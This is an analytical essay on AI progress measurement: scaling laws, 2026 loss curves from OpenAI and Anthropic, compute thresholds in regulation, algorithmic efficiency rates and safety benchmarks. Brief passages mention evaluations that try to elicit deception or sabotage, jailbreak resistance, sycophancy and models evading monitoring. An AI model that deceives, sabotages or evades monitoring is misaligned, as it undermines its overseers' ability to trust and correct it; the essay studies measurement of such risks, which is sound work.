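L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^α is the extra loss from using a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from using finite data. The exponents α and β set how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow.

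On this analysis, a developer with ten times the compute should make both the model and its training text about 3.2 times larger. DeepMind tested this advice by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters as its earlier model, Gopher, but more than four times as much training text. Chinchilla performed better for about the same compute. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al., 2024) later traced the disagreement to the 2020 study's methods. Kaplan's team had left part of each model out of its compute count and used training settings that did not suit small models.

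The 2022 equation also needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the data from a published chart and found that the equation fitted them poorly. With their constants, the equation gives almost the same loss for Chinchilla but a different picture of how much further loss can fall:

| Version | E | α | β | Calculated loss for Chinchilla | Part above E |
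|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| Corrected | 1.82 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 1.97 | 0.16 |

The calculated losses differ by less than 2%, but the part of the loss that a developer could still remove is over a third smaller in the corrected version. Like the curves fitted to METR's time horizons, the two equations give nearly the same values for existing models but different limits.

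The best evidence that scaling laws are projectible is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted this loss from models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results. It measured the loss on code from its own codebase, much like the data behind Pachocki's chart.

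Few AI forecasts have reached four orders of magnitude beyond their data. But this one depended on OpenAI keeping the same training method, and the errors of the 2020 study show how much such details matter. The law relating loss to compute is therefore well supported, but conditional on the training method and the mix of data. A forecaster can rely on it for a larger model built in the same way, and should check it again when the developer changes the architecture or the training text.

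### Loss and time

If a developer divides its compute between model size and data in the best way, the equation simplifies to

L = E + K/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β),

where K is another constant. The corrected exponents give γ ≈ 0.18, so ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above E.

To turn this into a trend over time, one also has to know how fast compute grows. Suppose *effective compute*, which counts a better training method as if it were extra compute, grows by a factor g each year. The yearly fall in loss is then roughly

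γ × ln g × (L − E).

The scaling law gives γ and E, but g depends on the developer's budget and on what its researchers invent. If a company trains its next three base models with the same resources and methods, its trend will be flat even though the law still holds. If g stays constant, loss falls less each year because L − E shrinks, so steady growth in effective compute can't produce the bend on OpenAI's chart.

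### OpenAI's two slopes

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two joined lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of four to ten.

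The range is wide partly because the earlier rate is close to zero. If the later rate stays at 0.156, a factor of four implies an earlier rate of 0.039 and a factor of ten implies 0.016, a difference of only 0.023 a year. The difference between the earlier and later rates, about 0.13 a year, is a more stable measure of the break than their ratio.

The earlier line also covers two periods with very different rates. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, so loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The earliest versions of GPT-3.5 date from March 2022 and GPT-4 from March 2023, so the rate was at least 0.08 a year, and higher if one counts from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Loss then almost stopped falling. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, which was almost three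 years older. The one clear improvement in between was GPT-4.5, a larger model.

The 2026 rate is therefore about seven times the average since 2022, but at most twice the rate between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If an analyst started the series at GPT-4, the slope before 2026 would be even closer to zero, and the same 2026 data would show an acceleration far greater than sevenfold.

### Whether the break is a measurement artefact

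The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's chart came from how the company measured loss. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but considers it possible, and adds that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of held-out data. A small sample matters less here than it would for a single score, because every model predicts the same text. Unusually difficult files in the sample would raise every model's loss, but they could still distort the trend if they happened to suit the newer models.

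OpenAI's chart may also not correct for a change of *tokenizer*, the component that splits text into tokens. OpenAI introduced a new one with GPT-4o in 2024. Suppose a piece of code takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and 960 with the new one. A model with the new tokenizer that predicts the code exactly as well as GPT-4 has the same total loss, 910, but it looks worse because each token contains more text, which raises the loss per token from 0.910 to 0.948.

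An error of that size would have hidden some real progress after GPT-4. Spread over the three years before the break, 0.038 is about 0.013 a year, so the true earlier rate would be 0.035 a year and the acceleration about 4.5-fold. This correction changes the ratio a lot but leaves the later slope unchanged. GPT-4o's tokenizer can't have caused a fall that began almost two years after its introduction.

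Code-heavy training is a better candidate. If recent models train on more code, their loss on OpenAI's codebase could fall quickly while their loss on other text falls slowly or not at all. The ranking of models trained on different datasets sometimes changes when researchers test them on code instead of web text, as Lourie and colleagues found with RedPajama and C4.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov checked this with 19 open-weight models. Ivanov measured their base models' losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, using only text written after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, and which one was used hardly affected the estimate of how much ability rises at a fixed loss. Ivanov concludes that the focus on code doesn't matter much.

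This is reassuring for OpenAI's chart but not decisive. The open models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and larger models tend to predict every sort of text better, which alone would produce a strong correlation even if newer models had a special advantage on code. Also, OpenAI used one dataset, while each of Ivanov's mixes combined three, and the correlations between individual datasets were not always as strong. If OpenAI also published its models' losses on ordinary prose, anyone could see whether the bend appears there too.

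Anthropic's data are another partial check. Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). METR then updated its analysis, and Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies use different data, so an oddity in OpenAI's dataset can't explain both curves. But both measure loss on their own code, according to oaoage's Japanese account, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), so a shift towards code could explain them.

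### Two years of research arriving at once

The LessWrong user gw thinks public information already explains most of the break. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) recounts that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described Spud, a base model from about March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. GPT-6.2 Astra's base model seems to have followed five to six months later. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so a new run would fit in that gap.

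In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, then used computing power it had accumulated to scale up several times in quick succession. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out of the analysis.

The scaling law somewhat supports this reading. We can use the formula for the yearly fall to calculate the growth in effective compute that METR's two slopes imply. OpenAI has not published E for its code, so the table below shows results for three values, assuming γ = 0.18 and an average loss of 0.90 before the break and 0.82 after it.

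| Assumed E | Yearly growth before the break | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 times | 2.9 times |
| 0.4 | 1.3 times | 7.9 times |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 51 times |

These figures are rough, because the exponent was fitted to other models and other text and may not suit OpenAI's code. But in every row, growth before the break is very low for a company that was buying much more computing power each year, so the flat period needs explaining at least as much as the steep one. Growth after the break is extraordinary only if E is high, meaning that OpenAI's models are already close to the lowest possible loss.

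Anthropic's curve also fits gw's account. A company without a backlog should show a smaller break, and Anthropic does. METR attributes part of the difference between the companies to the fact that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. But Anthropic's loss still seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, and OpenAI's failed training runs can't explain that.

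The competing explanation is that pretraining research has sped up. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes this idea as one in which AI would contribute to the discoveries. If AI has already begun to speed up the research, loss should keep falling quickly after OpenAI has used up its backlog.

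The explanations therefore disagree about future models. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from the model at 0.76, the time to reach that range depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly fall in loss | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 (METR's rate since February 2026) | 5 months | 6 months |
| 0.06 (average from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76) | 12 months | 16 months |
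| 0.022 (METR's earlier rate) | 33 months | 44 months |

If 2026 was a year of catching up, the middle row is the most sensible forecast, because it averages the delay and the recovery. The top row requires the new pace to continue, and nine months of data from one company can't establish that it will, especially when those months began with a known one-off event. The bottom row would require another long pause, and there is no sign of one.

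Unreleased models are further evidence, but their dates may not be comparable with those of released models. OpenAI's chart ends with an internal model that has an even lower loss, which METR left out of its fit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, describes three internal models at the end of Anthropic's curve, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model's loss is much lower. If a chart dates old models by release and new ones by internal testing, the newest points are too far left by the time between testing and release, which makes the end of the curve too steep.

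Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would test the explanations much better than a few more months of data plotted by date. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as GPT-4, OpenAI just used more compute. If they lie well below it, the company found better methods, though the chart wouldn't show whether it found them in 2026 or in the two years before.

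### Reasoning models at the same loss

Even a reliable forecast of loss would not be a forecast of ability. Kaplan made this point partly with OpenAI's own models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives their losses and their scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
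| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss as one another but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The reason is that researchers measure the loss of the base model, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems. This later training can change how the model uses its predictions without making the base model better at predicting text. For example, suppose a model finds the right answer in 20% of attempts. If it learns to make ten independent attempts and recognise a correct answer, it will succeed 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, of the time. Its pretraining loss stays the same because the base model hasn't changed.

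Loss still matters when post-training is similar. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lacked large-scale training in reasoning, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower limit on what a model can do, but not an upper one.

### A break in loss without a break in ability

In 2026 the mismatch reversed. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster, but Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in either the ECI or the MCI, the index Kinniment and colleagues introduced.

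By a rough calculation, the mismatch is about a factor of three. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and AECI rose by 10 points, or about 360 points per unit of loss. At that rate, METR's figure for the fall in loss, 0.156 a year, would add 56 points a year. Yet Epoch AI's trend for the whole frontier, which Ivanov cites, is 16.6 points a year on the ordinary ECI, where points are about the same size. If OpenAI's models followed that trend, each unit of loss added at most 106 points, and that assumes lower loss produced the entire gain. The 360-point figure comes from only two models, and GPT-4.5's newer post-training may account for some of its lead. Even so, a conversion rate that is wrong by a factor of three within two years is too unreliable to use in a forecast.

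Lewis compares loss to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence but not linearly. Equal falls in loss may therefore bring unequal gains in ability. That could explain a gradual change in how much ability improves for each fall in loss, but not why ability shows no break when loss does. If ability depended smoothly on loss alone, a sudden sevenfold change in how fast loss falls would cause a sevenfold change in how fast ability improves, for the same reason that smoothly stretching ECI's scale can't remove a break. Either something besides loss must have changed too, or the break in loss is at least partly an artefact.

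METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed a candidate in a note on 5 December. They think models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text a model writes while working on a problem. A model that gets better at this can gain on benchmarks while its base model's loss hardly changes. ECI and MCI both let models use output tokens flexibly, so they capture progress from both lower loss and better token use. The balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

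This explains 2024 and 2025 well. OpenAI's slope on the ECI roughly doubled around the arrival of reasoning models, as nostalgebraist found, while its loss was flat. For 2026, the explanation works only if progress in using output tokens slowed down by about as much as progress from lower loss sped up. That coincidence is less surprising if OpenAI has a limited number of researchers and moved some of them from improving the use of output tokens to lowering loss.

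METR describes such notes as unfinished work that gets less review than its reports. But others can test the hypothesis by making models answer benchmark questions immediately, or within a short fixed number of tokens, which would leave them little opportunity to use the second skill. If the hypothesis is right, their scores should show a break in 2026 like the one in loss. If there is no break, the artefact explanation becomes more likely.

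### Ability at a fixed loss

OpenAI's series has too few models, and their post-training changed too much, to show how much ability usually rises without a fall in loss. Ivanov estimated this from the 19 open models, all reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss, after adjusting the losses for differences between tokenizers. The fit accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

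Among models with the same pretraining loss, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The frontier of open reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period. So about 52% of the open frontier's pace (interval 35% to 75%) would have continued with no improvement in loss.

The result held under small changes of method, and results from larger changes, such as using only one developer's models, stayed within the margins of error. But release date stands for everything apart from loss that changed over those 18 months, including better training in reasoning but also more practice on tasks like those in the ECI. Some developers of open models also train them on the outputs of stronger closed models, a source of improvement that frontier companies don't have. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to closed models.

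The share is also unlikely to be constant. From GPT-4o to o3, almost all of the gain came without any change in loss. In 2026 OpenAI's loss fell quickly, and the share was probably much smaller. The 52% is therefore an average for open models in one period. It is good evidence that a large part of progress doesn't show up in loss, but a forecaster shouldn't use it to convert a future loss into a capability score.

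### Loss as a limit on developers

Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. If Ivanov's estimate applied to closed models, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, and could slow it by less because developers would put more effort into post-training.

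A limit would also give companies a reason to report a high loss, whereas until now they have wanted to lower it. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, its loss on ordinary text is infinite, though it could be extremely capable. A much subtler version would be enough. Suppose one token in a thousand is a certain punctuation mark, and a developer trains the base model to give that mark a probability of one in a billion. This adds about 0.02 to the loss, nearly as much as OpenAI's loss fell in a typical year before 2026. The developer could undo the change in post-training.

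Companies could also move the number in less obvious ways. oaoage reports Kaplan's concern that the training set-up and the format of the evaluation can affect it. Faisal points out that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Anthropic also objects, in Lorica's summary, that companies held at a limit could spend the time finding better training methods. When the limit rose, they would apply them all at once and loss would fall steeply, much as gw thinks it did at OpenAI in 2026.

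These problems are less serious for outsiders who only want to follow progress, if developers report loss on the same data and correct for tokenizers in the same way. Kaplan supports sharing loss data but wants to combine it with a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is accelerating research.

The step from loss to particular abilities has the least support. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss on OpenAI's chart. OpenAI could say that groundbreaking mathematics began at about 0.76 only after it had happened. Nobody has yet made a successful forecast of the kind OpenAI makes for 0.68 to 0.70. That forecast also leaves out post-training, which could let models reach those capabilities at a higher loss, as happened when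 o3 overtook GPT-4.5.

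## Training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Years before OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves in late 2026, legislators who wanted to single out the most capable models chose to measure *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, which a developer can calculate in advance. They assumed that the models that need watching are those trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Forecasters often add that *algorithmic efficiency* is improving, with better methods cutting the compute needed for a given ability severalfold each year. If so, a fixed compute threshold soon stops separating the strongest models from the rest.

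### Where legislators drew the line

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, therefore took about 6 × 10^23 operations. A training run of 10^25 operations is about 17 times as large. A run of 10^26 would take almost four months on 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, if each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second.

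The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI "with systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10^25 operations (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The United States set a threshold of 10^26 in Executive Order 14110 and in its AI Diffusion Framework, both of which the Trump administration dropped in 2025. California's SB 53 also uses 10^26, and counts operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

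Compute thresholds once worked well because more compute lowers a model's loss and developers used similar methods, so the developers who used the most compute usually had the best models. Only rich companies could afford that much compute, and they also had the most users. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP was therefore correlated with several other properties for a common reason, much as properties cluster in Boyd's account of natural kinds.

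Loss falls smoothly as training compute passes 10^25 operations, and two models just above and just below that threshold would have been nearly alike. The threshold was chosen for convenience from the start, although the trend it divides is real. The inference from compute to ability also depended on the methods of the time. Legislators were in effect relying on the predicate "trained with more than 10^25 operations by the methods of about 2023", but the law didn't mention the methods.

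### Capable models below the line

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user backslashN adds that many used considerably less and that Anthropic has confirmed the figures include post-training.

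In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP in training. If so, a threshold at that level could still cover the company's strongest models while missing others that were at the frontier when they came out.

Compute has become a worse guide to capability because of reinforcement learning as well as better methods and data. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so o3's lead over GPT-4o came from post-training. California's law counts post-training operations, but they can add far more capability than the same number used in pretraining. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics benchmarks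 as much as they would have with ten times the pretraining compute. At that rate, a reasoning model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations would match a conventional one trained with 2 × 10^26, but a threshold of 10^26 would cover only the conventional model.

Training compute also leaves out the compute used when people run the model. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *More compute, more capability* that letting AI agents use more compute on a task changes how capable they appear, how hard a task they can solve, and how fast the frontier seems to move. A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's outputs, which is called *distillation*. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

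### The case for a cheap first filter

The case for compute thresholds does not require them to measure danger precisely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats them as an initial filter that regulators should update and combine with other measures. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), lawmakers use them mainly because they are an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. Capability tests can't do this because they require an existing model. EU law also allows exceptions to its threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, and a provider can argue that a model above it does not pose such a risk.

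This answers the complaint that some models above the threshold are harmless, since a closer look will identify them. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about missed models, because a filter helps only if few dangerous models fall below it. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed 10^25 instead. It expects the lower threshold to affect its own models more than most competitors' because it believes it trains more efficiently.

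The investor David Sacks objected in October that a draft bill with the lower threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The trend in budgets gives his objection some support. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI likewise concludes that regulators will have to either handle many models or raise the threshold over time.

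Larger training budgets are a reason to raise the compute threshold, but better methods are a reason to lower it, so no single number can keep the list of covered models short and also catch every capable model. Training compute above 10^26 operations still predicts that a developer has great resources, and compute still roughly predicts which models are stronger among those trained by similar methods in the same year. However, compute below the threshold is now poor evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

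### How researchers compute a yearly rate

Suppose developers need C₁ operations to reach a certain score at one date, and C₂ operations T years later. The yearly gain in efficiency is

(C₁ / C₂)^(1/T).

If training a model to reach a given score took 9 × 10^23 operations in 2022 and 10^23 in 2024, algorithmic efficiency improved ninefold in two years, or threefold a year. At that rate, 10^25 operations in 2024 provided as much effective compute as 9 × 10^25 in 2022.

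Researchers have to estimate efficiency gains from whatever models companies release, which can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Ho gives this as an example of an estimate to ignore.

Statistical models of many releases give steadier figures. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that pretraining efficiency improves about threefold a year, with an updated 95% interval of 1.5 to 64. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the Epoch AI paper behind the ECI, gave sixfold, but a simpler regression on the same question gave twentyfold. Ho now concedes that the 2024 model has a serious flaw, because it assumed that all laboratories had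 equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low. Ho's current guess, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

### One pair of methods, two rates

All these figures treat a better method as a fixed multiplier on compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by training small models of different designs. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which the Transformer replaced after 2017.

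The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to bring the loss to 3.4 above its floor, and 29 times as much to bring it to 2.5 above the floor, which takes larger models. If six years separate the two methods, the same change in method is an efficiency gain of 1.41-fold a year at the first scale and 1.75-fold a year at the second.

The gap widens because the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. If the loss above the floor is proportional to C^(−α) for the new method and C^(−β) for the old one, then

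gain = k × C^(1 − β/α),

where C is the compute the old method uses and k is a constant. Gundlach and colleagues measured α at 0.093 and β at 0.067, so the exponent is about 0.28, and each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the gain. With equal exponents, the gain would be the same at every scale.

This can make a single invention look like steady progress. Steven Byrnes imagines a world in which developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and then only build larger ones. If Transformers' advantage over LSTMs is ten times greater at 2025's scale than at 2018's, the usual method would show an extra tenfold gain, or 39% a year, even though nobody has improved an algorithm since the switch.

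Gundlach and colleagues think much of the historical gain in algorithmic efficiency depends on scale. Extrapolating their results to 2023 compute budgets, they accounted for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes whose benefit depends on scale: the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction to the 2020 scaling laws. Most other changes they tested saved less than half the compute.

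The extrapolation is long, from experiments with at most about 10^18 operations to budgets of around 10^22. Varying the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives a total gain of between 485-fold and 35,860-fold, or between 1.8-fold and 2.6-fold a year. The two changes account for most of the gain throughout that range, so their importance is better established than the size of the total.

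The choice of baseline matters even more. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger *mixture-of-experts* models, Transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. The series gains 63% a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs, but nothing when measured against ordinary Transformers, over which it has a constant twofold advantage. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites other work in which the mixture-of-experts advantage also grows with scale, so zero is probably too low. The rate still depends on the baseline, so a forecast isn't definite unless it states which baseline it uses.

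### What counts as an algorithm

Estimates of efficiency gains depend on the score used as well as the scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of training recipes and text collections published between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss can't be compared fairly between models trained on different text. With 10^19 operations, better data increased efficiency 12-fold and better recipes increased it 3.7-fold.

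One newer collection, the Pile, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. It includes medical papers, patents and computer code, which help little with everyday English questions. A programming benchmark might have reversed that result, and Patel and Han expect that other benchmarks would give very different figures.

Separate gains also can't simply be multiplied. Multiplying the gains from data and recipes gives 44-fold, but Patel and Han measured a combined rate of 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found the same problem with their own list of changes, which together gave 7.9-fold rather than the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying their separate gains.

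| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Released models, by capability index | 6 |
| Forethought, growing budgets | Methods of 2017 and 2025, by loss | 3.5 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Published models, by loss | 3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Methods of 2012 and 2023, by loss, with growing budgets | 2.1 |
| Forethought, fixed at 10^18 operations | Methods of 2017 and 2025, by loss | 1.9 |
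| Patel and Han, fixed at 10^19 operations | Recipes and data of 2019 and 2025, by easy benchmarks | 1.57 |

The two Forethought figures come from totals of 21,400-fold and 155-fold, which are both based on the work of Gundlach and colleagues and differ only in whether compute grows. Even the lower total comes mostly from the switch to Transformers, so it is weak evidence of what a developer with a fixed budget would gain next year.

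In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that the term "algorithmic progress" groups together changes that behave differently. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning method, apart from the Transformer, have given less than a tenfold efficiency gain since 2018. Gains from better use of chips are limited because no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time. Better data and distillation matter a great deal. Techniques that let models handle longer texts or reason before answering are hard to express as a saving in compute.

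Byrnes uses this to argue that three similar figures agree less than they seem to: Epoch AI's halving time of eight months, a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a threefold yearly fall in the cost of running models. The last is about using models, not training them, and Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some progress twice. Suppose a company doubles its chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers restore it to 60%. The company has twice the useful compute, but an analyst who credits the engineers with a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and multiplies it by the doubled chips gets three times.

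The estimated rate of progress can depend heavily on which gains are labelled "algorithmic efficiency". A small model called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of training, against about $43,000 in 2019, a roughly 600-fold fall. Byrnes suggests that this might be 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning methods, 2.5-fold from better use of the chips and 8-fold from data. The total cost fell 2.5-fold a year, but on this split the learning methods alone would give only 1.26-fold a year. Byrnes chose the split to see whether these factors could explain the total, so it is an illustration rather than a measurement.

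### How long a lower threshold would last

Anyone who sets a compute threshold needs one of these rates to know when to revise it. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets ln 10 / ln g years of progress. That is 1.3 years if g is 6, 2.1 years if g is 3, and 5.1 years if g is 1.57.

The sixfold rate is the most relevant to a law about capable models because it is based on what finished models can do. The slower rates leave out reinforcement learning, which produced much of the recent progress. A legislator can therefore expect lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 to last a year or two rather than five. A developer planning its next pretraining run would be better guided by a rate measured on loss, at a similar scale and against its current method. None of the rates supports a forecast over a decade, because in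 three or four years developers may be using methods that nobody has yet tested.

A hard cap on training runs might stay effective for longer. One proposed treaty would forbid runs above 10^24 operations, and the proposal assumes that efficiency improves threefold a year. Forethought argues that if much of that gain appears only at larger scales, developers under the cap would miss it. The Claude models of 2026 are some evidence against relying on this, because they kept improving below 10^26 operations. However, Nesov suspects that at least one of them learned from the larger Mythos. If a cap applied to every developer, there would be no larger model to learn from.

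## Safety scores, incident counts and what they measure

A compute threshold sorts models by how much computation their developers used to train them. To judge whether models are becoming safer, people look instead at *safety benchmarks*, which score models on behaviour such as honesty, bias or refusing dangerous requests, and at counts of reported accidents and misuse.

AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that competition has pushed AI companies towards better *alignment*, meaning that models behave as their developers and users intend. Its evidence includes scores from Petri, an AI agent that puts other models through long, realistic scenarios and tries to elicit deception or sabotage. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also says that more capable models are more aligned on several measures, but argues that the improvement is too small given the higher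 stakes.

Rising safety scores reflect a trend in safety only if they measure safety and not something else that is also rising. To project the trend to untested behaviour, a forecaster also needs evidence that the failures the tests cover are correlated with the failures they leave out.

### Safety tests that follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether models scored better on safety benchmarks simply because they were more capable. They rescaled the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks so that each benchmark had the same average and spread. They then used *principal component analysis* to weight the 12 results so that their sum varied as much as possible between models. This sum became each model's capability score and captured about 71% of the variation between models.

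Next they scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model, and calculated its rank correlation with the capability score. The correlation is 1 if both scores rank the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation was little different from another capability benchmark.

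| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ethical violations in text games | −0.53 |
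| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated strongly with capability. A developer could raise its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model and then present the result as progress in safety, which the researchers call *safetywashing*.

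The figures in the middle of the table are uncertain. With 26 models, two unrelated rankings have a correlation beyond ±0.39 about one time in twenty, so the jailbreak figure is only weak evidence that more capable models were easier to attack. The WMDP figure is strong but unsurprising, because WMDP tests hazardous knowledge and counts wrong answers as safe. Scores were almost certain to fall as models learned more.

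The scoring rule can decide whether a benchmark tracks capability. A model is well *calibrated* if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Let c be the model's confidence in an answer and p(c) the share of such answers that are right. The Brier score is then

E[(p(c) − c)²] + E[p(c)(1 − p(c))].

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.0475, so the second looks five times better. Across the language models, performance on the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96. For a measure based on the first term alone, the correlation was 0.20.

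### When a capability gain is also a safety gain

A model that gives fewer wrong drug doses harms fewer patients, whether its developer improved it through safety research or just made it larger. Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they object to how credit and priorities are assigned. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of their paper, argues that problems which shrink as models improve need less of the limited effort available for safety.

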